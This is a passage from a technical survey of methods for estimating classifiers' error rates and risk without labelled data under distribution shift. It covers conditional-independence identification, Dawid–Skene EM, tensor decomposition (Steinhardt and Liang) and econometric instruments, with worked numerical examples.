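The calculation uses no labels from the source or the target, so the size of the shift doesn't matter as long as the classifiers are conditionally independent on the target. Unlike the single-classifier formula of Donmez and colleagues, it also works at a prevalence of one half, where $T$ is zero and $v$ is 0.25. However, with seven equations for seven unknowns, no equation is left over to test the independence assumption. If two classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, the formulas will usually return plausible but wrong error rates.

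With a finite sample, $T$ is the hardest of these averages to estimate. Its standard error with 1,000 items is about 0.0036, a third of its true magnitude. If sampling noise changed $T$ from −0.0101 to −0.0065 and left the other averages exact, the estimated prevalence would be 0.565. Classifier 1's estimated sensitivity would rise to 0.92 and its estimated specificity would fall to 0.77, but its estimated error rate would be 0.144, close to the correct value of 0.14. In this example, noise in $T$ affects the estimated error rate much less than the estimated sensitivity and specificity.

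The estimates are less stable when one classifier is nearly useless. If classifier 3 had a Youden index of 0.02, its covariances with the other two would be about 0.003, and their standard errors would be about 0.0024 even with 10,000 items. The formula for $J_1$ divides one of these covariances by the other. Econometricians encounter the same weak identification when they use a weak instrument.

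### The relabelling problem

The seven equations have two solutions, and exchanging the names of the two classes turns one into the other. The prevalence becomes 0.4, every Youden index changes sign, and the error rates become 0.86, 0.80 and 0.74. The covariances stay the same because each contains a product of two indices. $T$ also stays the same because the product of three indices and $1-2q$ both change sign. To choose between the solutions, an evaluator must assume that the classifiers are better than chance.

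This assumption can be weakened. If all three covariances are positive, the Youden indices all have the same sign, so it is enough to know that one classifier is better than chance. If classifier 3 alone had a negative index, its covariances with the other two would be negative. The evaluator would then know that its index has the opposite sign to theirs, but not whether it or the other two are better than chance. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, assume that more than half of the classifiers are better than random. Steinhardt and Liang instead compute the smallest risk over all ways of relabelling the classes, which they call the optimistic risk. It can be far too low if the model has the labels reversed.

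Better than chance here means a positive Youden index, not an error rate below one half. At a prevalence of 0.9, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.9 has an index of 0.3 but an error rate of 0.55. A classifier that labels everything positive has an error rate of only 0.1, but its index is zero, so it is useless as one of the three.

### More than two classes

Counting equations and unknowns can be misleading when there are more classes. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) describes an example by Goodman with three hidden classes and four binary variables. The model has 14 unknowns and 15 free frequencies, but the frequencies it can produce vary in only 13 independent directions, so infinitely many parameter values give the same distribution.

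Joseph Kruskal proved a more reliable criterion in 1977. For each classifier, write a matrix $M_j$ with one row for each of the $r$ true classes, listing the probabilities of the classifier's possible outputs on items of that class. Let $I_j$ be the largest number such that every set of $I_j$ rows is linearly independent. If every class has a positive share of the items, the classifiers are conditionally independent and

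$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \geq 2r + 2,$$

then the joint distribution of their outputs determines all three matrices and the class shares, up to relabelling.

For a binary classifier, the two rows are $(s_j, 1-s_j)$ and $(1-t_j, t_j)$, and the determinant of the matrix is $J_j$. Three informative classifiers therefore give 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, which just meets the requirement for two classes. If one of them guesses at random, the sum is 5 and the theorem no longer applies. The condition is sufficient for a unique solution, and *On Uniqueness in CANDECOMP/PARAFAC* (ten Berge and Sidiropoulos, 2002) examines whether it is also necessary.

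Allman and colleagues extended the theorem to more than three variables by combining the variables into three groups and treating each group as a single variable with many possible values. They proved that $2\lceil\log_2 r\rceil + 1$ binary variables are enough for $r$ classes, which means three for two classes and nine for ten classes. Three classifiers are enough for any number of classes if each can output every class. These results hold for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, which includes cases where two classes produce the same distribution of outputs. The evaluator must also know the number of classes.

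Kruskal's theorem establishes that the solution is unique but doesn't provide a way to compute it. Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade (2012), in *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models*, give a method that uses only pairs and triples of views. In the example, let $P$ contain the joint frequencies of the calls by classifiers 1 and 2, and let $P^+$ count only the items that classifier 3 also calls positive:

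$$P = \begin{pmatrix}0.448 & 0.172\\ 0.112 & 0.268\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P^+ = \begin{pmatrix}0.3056 & 0.0884\\ 0.0464 & 0.0596\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $P^+P^{-1}$ are 0.7 and 0.2, which are the probabilities that classifier 3 labels an item positive when it is truly positive and when it is truly negative, respectively. With more classes the matrices are larger, but the calculation is the same. Many earlier moment methods required averages of products of more variables as the number of classes grew, and those averages are very hard to estimate. Anandkumar and colleagues proved that the sample size their method needs grows only polynomially with the number of classes.

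### Dawid and Skene's iterative method

Most later work builds on a statistical method from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. In its model, each observer has a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each response for each true answer, and observers err independently given that answer. Dawid and Skene looked for the confusion matrices that make the recorded responses most probable.

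Scoring each classifier against the majority vote instead gives error rates that are too low in the example: 0.130, 0.154 and 0.202. The majority is wrong on about 10 percent of the items, and a classifier that makes the same mistakes is counted as correct on those items.

The expectation-maximisation algorithm, or EM, can start from the majority vote and improve on it by repeating two steps. The expectation step uses the current error rates to compute the probability that each item is positive, given the three classifiers' calls. The maximisation step recalculates the prevalence and the error rates, counting each item as partly positive and partly negative according to that probability. For example, classifier 1 alone calls 836 items positive, so the majority vote treats them as negative. The first expectation step gives each a 25 percent chance of being positive, and 39 percent of them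 actually are. After three rounds, the estimated error rates are 0.15, 0.19 and 0.25, and further rounds slowly approach the correct values.

Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". Each round increases the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum, where small changes make the fit worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, address this by choosing a better starting point. They divide the labellers into three groups, average each group's labels, and apply a method like that of Anandkumar and colleagues to the three averages. They proved that with enough labellers and items, a single round of EM from this starting point is nearly as accurate as any method can be. Their relabelling assumption applies to the group averages, so some labellers can be worse than chance.

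They tested the method on five collections of labels from online workers. In one, 39 workers each labelled the same 108 bird images. The majority vote was wrong on 24.1 percent of the images. EM was wrong on 11.1 percent when it started from the majority vote and on 10.1 percent when it used the new starting point. Across the five collections, the two versions of EM never differed by more than about one percentage point, so the new starting point mattered much less than using EM. They did not measure the accuracy of the estimated error rates.

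### Ranking classifiers by their covariances

The evaluator can rank the classifiers without the prevalence or the third moment. Since $c_{13} = vJ_1J_3$ and $c_{23} = vJ_2J_3$, the ratio $c_{13}/c_{23}$ equals $J_1/J_2$. In the example, this ratio is 0.084/0.072, or 7/6, so classifier 1 ranks above classifier 2.

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) extends this idea to any number of classifiers. If the classifiers are conditionally independent, their covariance matrix has rank one apart from its diagonal, so each off-diagonal entry is the product of two numbers from a single list. This list is proportional to the classifiers' Youden indices, and it is the leading eigenvector of the matrix once the diagonal is corrected. Ranking classifiers by Youden index also ranks them by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and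 specificity. The method requires independence only between pairs of classifiers, whereas the formula for $T$ requires it for triples.

Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 classifiers labelling 600 items, with balanced accuracies spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8. The method ranked the best classifier first at least 80 percent of the time and among the top five more than 99 percent of the time. The results were similar when a third of the classifiers predicted a different target. They also ran 33 standard learning algorithms on 17 real datasets. The independence assumption held approximately on some datasets, but many classifiers made identical errors on datasets with very sparse or high-dimensional inputs.

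Jaffe and colleagues extended the method from ranking classifiers to estimating their error rates. They estimate the Youden indices up to a common factor from the covariances, then use the third moments to find the prevalence, which determines that factor. Because they code calls as −1 and 1, their covariances are four times and their third moments eight times as large as those above, but the estimated rates are the same. They proved that the error of their estimates shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of items. No method can make the error shrink faster, because even an evaluator with all the labels would estimate the prevalence at that rate.

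They also proposed an alternative that tries a range of prevalences, computes the sensitivities and specificities each one implies, and keeps the prevalence that makes the observed calls most probable. This was more accurate in their simulations, but it assumes that all the classifiers are jointly independent given the label, not just within each group of three.

In one experiment, they trained ten classifiers to distinguish gamma rays from background events, each on its own random set of 200 examples, and applied them to about 19,000 events. They then combined the classifiers' votes, weighting each according to its estimated sensitivity and specificity. Over 30 repetitions, these weights improved balanced accuracy by about 2 percent on average compared with those of Parisi and colleagues, and both methods clearly beat the majority vote. This is only indirect evidence that the estimated error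 rates were correct, because good weights do not require very accurate error rates.

### Estimating error from agreement rates

In 2014, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, tested error estimates directly. Two binary classifiers agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are $e_i$ and $e_j$ and they are both wrong on a share $e_{ij}$ of the items, their agreement rate is

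$$a_{ij} = 1 - e_i - e_j + 2e_{ij}.$$

If the errors are independent, $e_{ij} = e_ie_j$ and the equation becomes $2a_{ij} - 1 = (1-2e_i)(1-2e_j)$. Three classifiers then give three equations for three error rates, with the solution

$$1 - 2e_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}},$$

provided that every error rate is below one half.

In the example, the agreement rates are 0.716, 0.668 and 0.644, and the estimated error rates are 0.145, 0.196 and 0.263. These estimates differ slightly from the correct values because the method assumes that errors are independent over all items, not within each class. Classifiers 1 and 3 both have different error rates on positive and negative items, so knowing whether one of them is wrong gives some information about the label, and therefore about whether the other is wrong. The two assumptions are equivalent for a pair when at least one of its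 classifiers has equal sensitivity and specificity, as classifier 2 does.

The main experiment used NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, a system that reads web pages and sorts noun phrases into categories such as rivers or beverages. For each of 15 categories, the researchers had about 20,000 labelled phrases and four classifiers, each using different evidence: the adjectives that occur with a phrase, the verbs that do, other surrounding words, and the phrase's spelling. They used the labels only to check the results. Under the assumption that three of the classifiers made independent errors, the estimated error rates differed from the true ones by 0.028 on average. Some estimates fell outside the range from 0 to 0.5, which showed that the assumption was false.

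The researchers then dropped the independence assumption. Four classifiers give 11 agreement rates, one for each group of two or more, but have 15 unknown individual and joint error rates, so infinitely many solutions fit. The researchers chose the one in which the joint error rates are closest to those of independent classifiers. The average miss fell to 0.005, and was still only 0.008 with 50 phrases per category. Some of the improvement may come from the fourth classifier, which the earlier calculation did not use.

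Choosing the solution with the least dependent errors is itself an assumption, because the classifiers' actual errors can be more dependent than the agreement rates require. This choice worked less well in a second experiment, in which classifiers used brain scans to identify which of two story passages a person was reading. The estimated error rates were off by an average of 0.110 with four classifiers and 0.044 with eight.

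Later papers in the same series add other sources of information. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell, 2016) uses a probabilistic model to estimate accuracies and combine the classifiers' outputs. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses logical constraints between categories. For example, if nothing can be both a fish and a city, and one classifier calls a phrase a fish while another calls it a city, at least one of them is wrong. Such a constraint can reveal mistakes even when the classifiers' errors are dependent, but only if the mistakes violate it. On four real datasets, the 2017 paper's estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracies.

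## Does the method extend to other losses and to large shifts?

The calculation for three classifiers extends to losses that depend on a model's confidence, and it works however far the target distribution is from the source. But the extension places a stronger requirement on the model, whose input must divide into three parts that are independent given the label. Steinhardt and Liang proved this result for a family of losses that includes log loss, which most classifiers minimise during training.

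Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 if it is 0.1. Two models with the same error rate can have very different log losses if one is more confident in its mistakes. Dawid and Skene's model can't measure this difference because it describes only which label each classifier output.

### The three-view assumption

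The assumption has two parts. On the target distribution, the input $x$ must split into three views $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ that are conditionally independent given the label $y$. The loss must also add up across the views:

$$L(x,y) = A(x) - \sum_{v=1}^{3} f_v(x_v,y).$$

Here $f_v(x_v,y)$ is the score for label $y$ that the model computes from view $v$ alone, and $A(x)$ does not depend on the label. Log loss has this form if the model adds the three views' scores for each label, exponentiates the totals, and divides by the sum of the exponentials to get probabilities. $A(x)$ is then the logarithm of that sum. A large neural network can compute each view's scores, as long as it uses only that view.

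Features within a view can depend on each other in any way. An analyst with more than three views can merge them into three. Only the scores need to be conditionally independent, not the views themselves. The standard hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise, does not split into a sum over views, but a modified version with a separate hinge loss for each view does.

The three classifiers from the earlier example can serve as the three parts of one model. Suppose each adds 1 to the score of the label it predicts and 0 to the other. If all three predict positive, the totals are 3 and 0, and the model assigns the positive label a probability of 0.95. If only two do, the probability is 0.73.

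Steinhardt and Liang define a conditional risk matrix for each view,

$$(M_v)_{ij} = E[f_v(x_v,i)\mid y=j],$$

which contains the average score for label $i$ on items whose true label is $j$. In the example, these are the classifiers' confusion matrices, so the first is

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.2\\ 0.1 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $\pi_j$ is the share of items with true label $j$, the risk is

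$$R = E[A(x)] - \sum_{j=1}^{k}\pi_j\sum_{v=1}^{3}(M_v)_{jj}.$$

The first term can be computed without labels. In the example, $A(x)$ is 3.049 on the 5,140 items where the classifiers agree and 2.313 on the other 4,860, so its average is 2.691. The diagonal entries sum to 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4 for positive items and 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 for negative ones. The risk is therefore 2.691 − 2.4 = 0.291, and averaging the loss over the hidden labels gives the same number.

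### Why averages are enough

Suppose each classifier adds either 0 or 2 to its chosen label's score, with equal probability, instead of always adding 1. The distribution of the scores changes, but their averages don't, so the second term of the risk is still 2.4. The first term changes, but the analyst can recompute it from unlabelled data. The formula never uses anything about the distribution of scores given the label except its averages.

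This matters because the full distribution is hard to estimate. With ten labels, each view produces ten real-valued scores. Without an assumption about the shape of their joint distribution, the number of examples needed to estimate it grows exponentially with the number of labels.

The averages come from moment conditions. Let $h_v$ be the list of $k$ scores from view $v$, and let $\mu_{vj}$ be column $j$ of $M_v$. The outer product, written $\otimes$, is the table of all products of the entries of two or more lists. Then

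$$E[h_v] = \sum_{j}\pi_j\,\mu_{vj},$$

$$E[h_v\otimes h_{v'}] = \sum_{j}\pi_j\,\mu_{vj}\otimes\mu_{v'j}\quad (v\neq v'),$$

$$E[h_1\otimes h_2\otimes h_3] = \sum_{j}\pi_j\,\mu_{1j}\otimes\mu_{2j}\otimes\mu_{3j}.$$

An analyst can estimate every left-hand side from unlabelled data. The first equation holds because an overall average is a weighted average of class averages. The other two use conditional independence in the same way as the earlier covariance formula. In the example, the entry for three positive scores is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.3056, which matches the 3,056 items that all three classifiers label positive.

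Economists have derived the same equations for other purposes. *Estimating multivariate latent-structure models* (Bonhomme, Jochmans and Robin, 2016) shows that the equations hold for any transformation of conditionally independent measurements, continuous or discrete, if the averages exist.

### Tensor decomposition

The third equation describes a $k \times k \times k$ table of numbers, or tensor. Tensor decomposition expresses it as a sum of $k$ simpler tables, each the outer product of three lists. A two-way table usually has infinitely many such decompositions, so two views are not enough. The three-way decomposition is unique, apart from the order and scaling of its parts, if in every view no class's average scores are a weighted combination of the other classes' average scores. The first two moment equations determine the scaling.

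Decomposing an arbitrary tensor is computationally intractable, but Anandkumar and Ge (2012) show in *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* that tensors built from these moments are an exception. The calculation begins with whitening, which uses the second moments to change coordinates so that the components become perpendicular. As *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) explains, whitening works only if the components are linearly independent.

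Power iteration then finds the components one at a time. It starts from a random direction, applies the tensor to it, rescales the result and repeats. In the whitened coordinates, component $j$ has weight $1/\sqrt{\pi_j}$, and each round squares the direction's coordinate along each component and multiplies it by that weight. In the example, the weights are 1.29 and 1.58. If the starting direction is (0.8, 0.6), the ratio of the second coordinate to the first starts at 0.75 and falls to 0.69, 0.58, 0.41, 0.21, 0.05 and 0.004 in successive rounds. The direction converges to the first component, whose weight of 1.29 implies a class share of 1/1.29² = 0.6. The algorithm subtracts that component, repeats the process to find the next, and finally reverses the change of coordinates to obtain the risk matrices.

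*Tensor Factorization via Matrix Factorization* (2015) instead collapses the tensor into several matrices, each along a different random direction. Without noise, these matrices have the same eigenvectors, so the algorithm looks for the eigenvectors that best fit all of them. The earlier eigenvalue calculation for three classifiers used only one such matrix, and it becomes unreliable when two classes have nearly equal eigenvalues. Bonhomme and colleagues also diagonalise several matrices together and prove that their estimates follow a bell curve in large samples, so an analyst can calculate standard errors.

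### Matching components to labels

The decomposition doesn't show which component belongs to which label, so Steinhardt and Liang choose the assignment that gives the lowest risk, called the optimistic risk. Ten labels allow 3,628,800 assignments, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching procedure, finds the best one for $k$ labels in a number of steps that grows only as $k^3$. The analyst then puts the matched matrices and class shares into the risk formula.

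In the example, the two assignments give risks of 0.291 and 2.091, so the algorithm reports 0.291 even if the labels have been swapped. The optimistic risk equals the true risk if, for each class, the correct label gives the model a lower average loss than any other label. A model can meet this condition and still make many mistakes.

### How much data the method needs

The main theorem gives a number of unlabelled examples that is enough to estimate the risk matrices and class shares to within $\varepsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$:

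$$m = \mathrm{poly}\!\left(k,\ \frac{1}{\pi_{\min}},\ \frac{1}{\lambda},\ \tau\right)\cdot\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

"Poly" stands for a polynomial that the theorem does not specify. Halving the error takes the usual four times as much data. Neither the input size nor the number of model parameters appears in the bound, so under the same conditions it is the same for a small model and a huge one.

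In an earlier version of their paper, Steinhardt and Liang say that the polynomial's dependence on the number of classes $k$ is roughly cubic in practice. But the result they borrow from Anandkumar and colleagues for the proof requires a sample size that grows at least as fast as $k^{10}$. The theorem therefore rules out exponential growth but doesn't show how many examples a particular evaluation needs.

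The share of the rarest class, $\pi_{\min}$, matters because the analyst needs enough items of every class. If one class makes up a thousandth of the target data, 10,000 items contain about ten examples of it. $\tau$ is the expected sum of the squared scores and tracks the variance of the loss. The analyst needs more data for models with large, variable scores because their averages are noisier.

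The last quantity, $\lambda$, is the smallest singular value among the three risk matrices and measures how close their columns are to being linearly dependent. If one view gives images of 3s and 8s the same average scores, $\lambda$ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee, even if the other two views separate these digits perfectly. $\lambda$ is similar to an instrument's covariance with the variable it is supposed to affect. In Steinhardt and Liang's proof, the required sample size grows with the square of a factor that grows as $1/\lambda^3$, so halving $\lambda$ multiplies the required sample size by at least 64.

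### Why the size of the shift does not matter

The bound contains no term for the distance between source and target. Importance weighting, a common method under covariate shift, is much more sensitive to that distance. It estimates the target risk from labelled source examples, weighting each one by how much more common its input is on the target than on the source. Amodei and colleagues note that the variance of these weights can be very large or even infinite unless the two distributions are close.

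For example, suppose night photographs make up 1 percent of 1,000 labelled source images and half of the target images. Each night photograph then gets a weight of 50, and ten images determine half of the estimate. If the source contains no night photographs, weighting cannot help. The three-view method needs no overlap between source and target, but a shift can break the independence the method relies on. If a dim camera took some of the target photographs, all three views of those images would be darker.

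### Sequences, exponential loss and subclasses

Steinhardt and Liang extend the theorem to models that label each item in a sequence, such as each word in a sentence. They assume that the labels form a Markov chain, in which each label depends on earlier ones only through the label just before it, and that each input depends only on its own label. The inputs before, at and after a position are then three views of the label there. The sequence's log loss splits into terms for single labels and for neighbouring pairs, and the method estimates each term separately. It leaves out the first and last labels because they lack a view on one side. One reviewer pointed out that the method needs many independent sequences, but users of such models often have only one.

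The exponential loss, which boosting algorithms use, is a product of three factors instead of a sum. Conditional independence still helps, because the expected product within a class equals the product of the expected factors. If $f_v$ now stands for the factor from view $v$, then

$$R = \sum_j \pi_j\,(M_1)_{jj}(M_2)_{jj}(M_3)_{jj}.$$

If the three factors average 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for some class, for example, the expected loss on that class is 0.21.

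Another extension weakens the independence assumption. People write the digit 4 with an open or a closed top, and this choice can affect several parts of the image, so the views are correlated among 4s. Within each of these two subclasses, the views may still be independent. The method then treats the subclasses as the hidden classes, but it needs more outputs from each view. Ten scores cannot distinguish eleven subclasses, because a risk matrix with ten rows has a rank of at most ten. The analyst also has to know how many subclasses there are and which label each belongs to.

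### Learning from a seed model

If we can estimate a model's risk without labels, we can also look for the model with the lowest estimated risk. For logistic regression with parameters $\theta$, the risk is

$$R(\theta) = E[A(\theta;x)] - \theta^{\top}\bar\phi,$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the expected sum of the features computed from the three views and the true label. The labels affect the risk only through this one list of numbers. The same tensor method estimates it, using about $d$ times as much data as estimating the risk of a fixed model, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Supervised learning needs more data than supervised evaluation by about the same factor.

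The analyst also needs a seed model, whose optimistic risk equals its true risk, to match the classes to their names. It can come from a few labelled examples or from a related domain. If the estimate of $\bar\phi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth and the parameters have length at most $\rho$, the learned model's risk is at most $2\varepsilon\rho$ above the lowest risk possible within that limit. The experiments use $\rho = 10$, so an error of 0.01 in $\bar\phi$ can raise the log loss by at most 0.2.

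### The experiment with handwritten digits

Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on a modified version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To make each image, they picked a digit, drew three images of it at random, and took every third pixel from each. The three sets of pixels are therefore independent given the digit.

They trained a model on 10,000 of these composite images and estimated its risk on 10,000 distorted ones without using their labels. The distortion dimmed each pixel according to the factor $\exp(a(r-0.4))$, where $r$ is the pixel's distance from the centre, scaled to a maximum of 1. They varied $a$ from 0, the training condition, to 10. At $a = 5$, the factor ranges from 0.14 at the centre to 20 at $r = 1$.

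They compared the estimates with the model's error on held-out source images, which does not depend on the distortion, and with its predictive entropy on the target. Predictive entropy is the log loss the model would have if its predicted probabilities were correct. The tensor method estimated the risk accurately over the whole range of distortion. Results improved slightly when they used the tensor result as the starting point for the generalised method of moments, which minimises a weighted sum of squared errors in the moment equations.

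Learning gave more mixed results. At large distortions, the adapted model performed about as well as one trained on labelled data from the target distribution. At small distortions, it was worse than the unadapted seed model, probably because noise in the estimated moments did more harm than the shift. When the seed model was trained on only 300 labelled examples, the results varied more, and the tensor decomposition sometimes gave a bad starting point. In those cases Steinhardt and Liang trained a different seed model with a smaller step size. An analyst without labels would need another way to detect a bad starting point, such as a poor fit to the moment equations.

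This experiment tests the estimator where its assumption is true, so it gives no evidence about ordinary images. In a real digit, one pen stroke crosses many neighbouring pixels, and most networks mix all parts of the input. The distortion was also the same for every image in a test set. If $a$ had varied from image to image, the views would have shared that variation and would not have been independent given the digit.

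### The reviewers' objections

Six reviewers assessed Steinhardt and Liang's paper for NIPS, a machine-learning conference, and most of them questioned the three-view assumption. The paper calls its assumptions "surprisingly weak", but one reviewer found the independence requirement rather strong. For example, if the features of each class follow a multivariate normal distribution, every covariance between features in different views must be zero. With 300 features divided equally among three views, 30,000 covariances must be zero for each class.

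Another reviewer compared the assumption to naive Bayes, in which all features are independent given the label, and wrote that this "almost never holds". The comparison overstates the assumption, because features within a view can be dependent. But it is right about the relation between views, which must be independent given the label. The assumptions are weak only in what they require of each view's distribution and of the shift.

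The same reviewer asked whether anyone could test the assumption and how wrong the estimates would be if it failed. The paper gives no bound on that error. A partial test is possible in principle, because ten labels give 1,330 moment equations for 309 unknowns, and a poor fit would show that something is wrong. Like the Sargan–Hansen test, it would miss some violations. Reviewers also noted that the additive form excludes some common losses, and one called the experiments, which used a single dataset, "a little underwhelming".

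Steinhardt and Liang acknowledge that the three-view assumption is the most restrictive part of their framework. They leave open whether the risk can still be estimated when the views are somewhat dependent, how many views that would take, and whether two independent views are enough for an upper bound on the risk. Later papers give partial answers. For example, *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats a shared cause of language-model judges' errors as a second hidden variable and applies the same tensor decomposition.

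### Normal scores instead of independent views

Steinhardt and Liang were optimistic about weaker assumptions partly because of a method that needs only one view. *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II* (Balasubramanian, Donmez and Lebanon, 2011) studies linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the input's features and predict the class from the sum's sign. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many features is often close to normally distributed within each class, even if the features are moderately dependent. The classifier's scores on unlabelled data then follow a mixture of two normal distributions, one for each class.

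The method takes the prevalence as known, fits the means and variances of the two distributions by maximum likelihood, and computes the expected loss from them. Suppose 70 percent of items are positive, and the fitted distributions have a mean of 2 for positive items, a mean of −1 for negative items, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. About 2.3 percent of positive items then have negative scores, and 15.9 percent of negative items have positive scores. The error rate is 0.7 × 0.023 + 0.3 × 0.159 = 0.064, and numerical integration gives a log loss of about 0.25.

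The relabelling problem appears here too. Knowing which class is more common is enough to solve it, because the larger component must be that class. If both classes are equally common, the two assignments fit equally well.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method on messages from online newsgroups. They trained classifiers to separate broad topics, such as science and computing, and tested them on different subtopics. In six tasks, the estimated log loss was within 1.0 to 4.4 percent of the true value. In the science and computing task, the true log loss was 0.709, worse than the 0.693 of a model that gives every label a probability of one half. The estimate was off by 0.009, so it would have revealed this failure. Unlike the tests on composite digits, these tests used real shifts, but the researchers still supplied the correct prevalence.

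The normal approximation works less well in the tails. For exponential loss, which a few extreme scores can dominate, the estimates in simulations were sometimes off by as much as 10. The approximation can also fail when a classifier gives weight to only a few features. When Balasubramanian and colleagues reduced images of digits from 256 dimensions to fewer than 150, the classifiers they trained with the method performed much worse than supervised ones. Small errors in the assumed prevalence did little harm, but large ones made the method useless.

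An analyst can partly check the assumption by comparing the fitted mixture with a histogram of the unlabelled scores. But a good fit doesn't prove that the two components are the two classes. In a collection of reviews, one component might consist mostly of book reviews and the other of film reviews, each with both favourable and unfavourable ones. The theory also covers only linear classifiers, and Balasubramanian and colleagues left open whether it could extend to non-linear ones.

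## Can an instrument or a proxy take the place of labels?

An instrument or a proxy can replace target labels only under an assumption that relates it to the model's errors. The tutoring calculation needed the pupils' test scores, but econometricians also use instruments when a variable is measured with error. Machine-learning researchers have adapted related methods to distribution shift. The table lists four uses.

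| Use | Labels needed | Main assumption | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further measurements of the hidden label | None | The measurements err independently given the label | Error rates |
| Two classifiers in two populations | None | The same, and error rates are equal in both populations | Error rates and prevalences |
| An instrument in the source data | Source only | The evaluator knows how the unobserved causes behave at deployment | Risk under squared loss |
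| A proxy for a hidden cause of the shift | Source only | Only the hidden cause changes its distribution | A predictor, and often the risk |

A proxy here is an observed, noisy measurement of the hidden variable that drives the shift. If patients at two hospitals differ in income but nobody recorded it, their home district could be a proxy.

### Another measurement of the hidden label

Suppose an economist wants to relate wages to education, but some people misreport their education. *Identification and estimation of nonlinear models with misclassification error using instrumental variables* (Hu, 2008) shows how to recover both the relation and the misreporting probabilities with an instrument, which could be a sibling's report of the same person's education. The argument requires the person's report, the sibling's report and the wage to be independent among people with the same true education.

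This is the three-view assumption with different names. In the example with three classifiers, classifier 1 corresponds to the person's report, classifier 2 to the instrument and classifier 3 to the wage. The matrix $P$ contained the joint frequencies of the calls by classifiers 1 and 2, and $P^+$ counted only the items that classifier 3 also called positive. Let the columns of $M_1$ and $M_2$ give the first two classifiers' call probabilities for each class. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of class shares, and $\Lambda$ the diagonal matrix of classifier 3's probabilities of a positive call. Conditional independence gives

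$$P = M_1 D M_2', \qquad P^+ = M_1 D\Lambda M_2', \qquad\text{so}\qquad P^+P^{-1} = M_1\Lambda M_1^{-1}.$$

The terms for classifier 2 and the class shares cancel, leaving an eigendecomposition with eigenvalues 0.7 and 0.2, as before. Its eigenvectors, each scaled to sum to one, are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), which are the columns of classifier 1's confusion matrix. The calculation needs $M_2$ to be invertible, so classifier 2's calls must depend on the label. It also needs the two eigenvalues to differ, so classifier 3's calls must depend on the label too.

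The eigenvectors come in no particular order, which is the relabelling problem again. Hu offers two solutions. The first assumes that people are always more likely to tell the truth than to misreport. For a binary classifier, this means a sensitivity and a specificity above one half, which is stricter than a positive Youden index. The second assumes a direction for the outcome, for example that wages rise with education, and allows almost any pattern of misreporting. Similarly, an evaluator who knows that classifier 3 has a positive Youden index can match the eigenvalue of 0.7 to the positive class without assuming anything about classifier 1's accuracy.

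When the hidden variable is continuous, the evaluator also has to fix its scale. Hu and Schennach (2008), in *Instrumental Variable Treatment of Nonclassical Measurement Error Models*, assume that the measurement error has a mean, median or mode of zero at every true value. For example, suppose a model predicts patients' blood pressure $y$, and two devices also measure it. We measure everything as deviations from the average, and assume that device 1 is right on average at every true pressure. In the simplest case the prediction is $f = by$ plus noise, and we observe var(f) = 0.84 and these covariances:

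- 0.8 between the prediction and device 1
- 0.4 between the prediction and device 2
- 0.5 between the two devices

If the three errors are independent, $b$ is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and the variance of true pressure is 0.8/0.8 = 1. The prediction's noise then has a variance of 0.84 − 0.64 = 0.2. The model's expected squared error is $(1-0.8)^2 \times 1 + 0.2 = 0.24$, which we calculated without knowing anyone's true blood pressure. But if device 1 exaggerates every deviation by a quarter, the same calculation gives about 0.40 instead of the true 0.24, and we can't detect the mistake from the covariances alone.

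### Language models as instruments for each other

Espinal Maya (2026), in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, proposes using one language model's score as an instrument for another's. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 18,796 work tasks from 0 to 100 for how much generative AI could help with them, and Claude Sonnet 4 also rated about a fifth of them. In a regression of wages on Haiku's ratings, averaged by occupation, the coefficient was 0.080. Using Sonnet's ratings as an instrument raised it to 0.100. We would expect an increase if noise in the ratings had pulled the first estimate towards zero.

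The correction is valid if the two models' errors are independent. Espinal Maya also compared both models with GPT-4o mini on 114 tasks. The two Claude models' ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, while GPT-4o mini's correlations with them were 0.41 and 0.31. Espinal Maya concludes that models from the same family make better instruments.

This advice is risky because shared errors also raise the correlation. Suppose the true quantity has a variance of 1 and each model's error has a variance of 0.5. If the errors are independent, the models' ratings have a correlation of 0.67, and the instrument recovers the correct slope. If the errors have a covariance of 0.3, the correlation rises to 0.87, but the estimated slope falls to 1/1.3, or 77 percent, of the true one. If all three models' errors were independent, the squared correlation between Haiku's ratings and the true quantity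 would be 0.77 × 0.41/0.31 = 1.02, which is impossible. With only 114 tasks, sampling noise could explain this, but so could errors that the two Claude models share.

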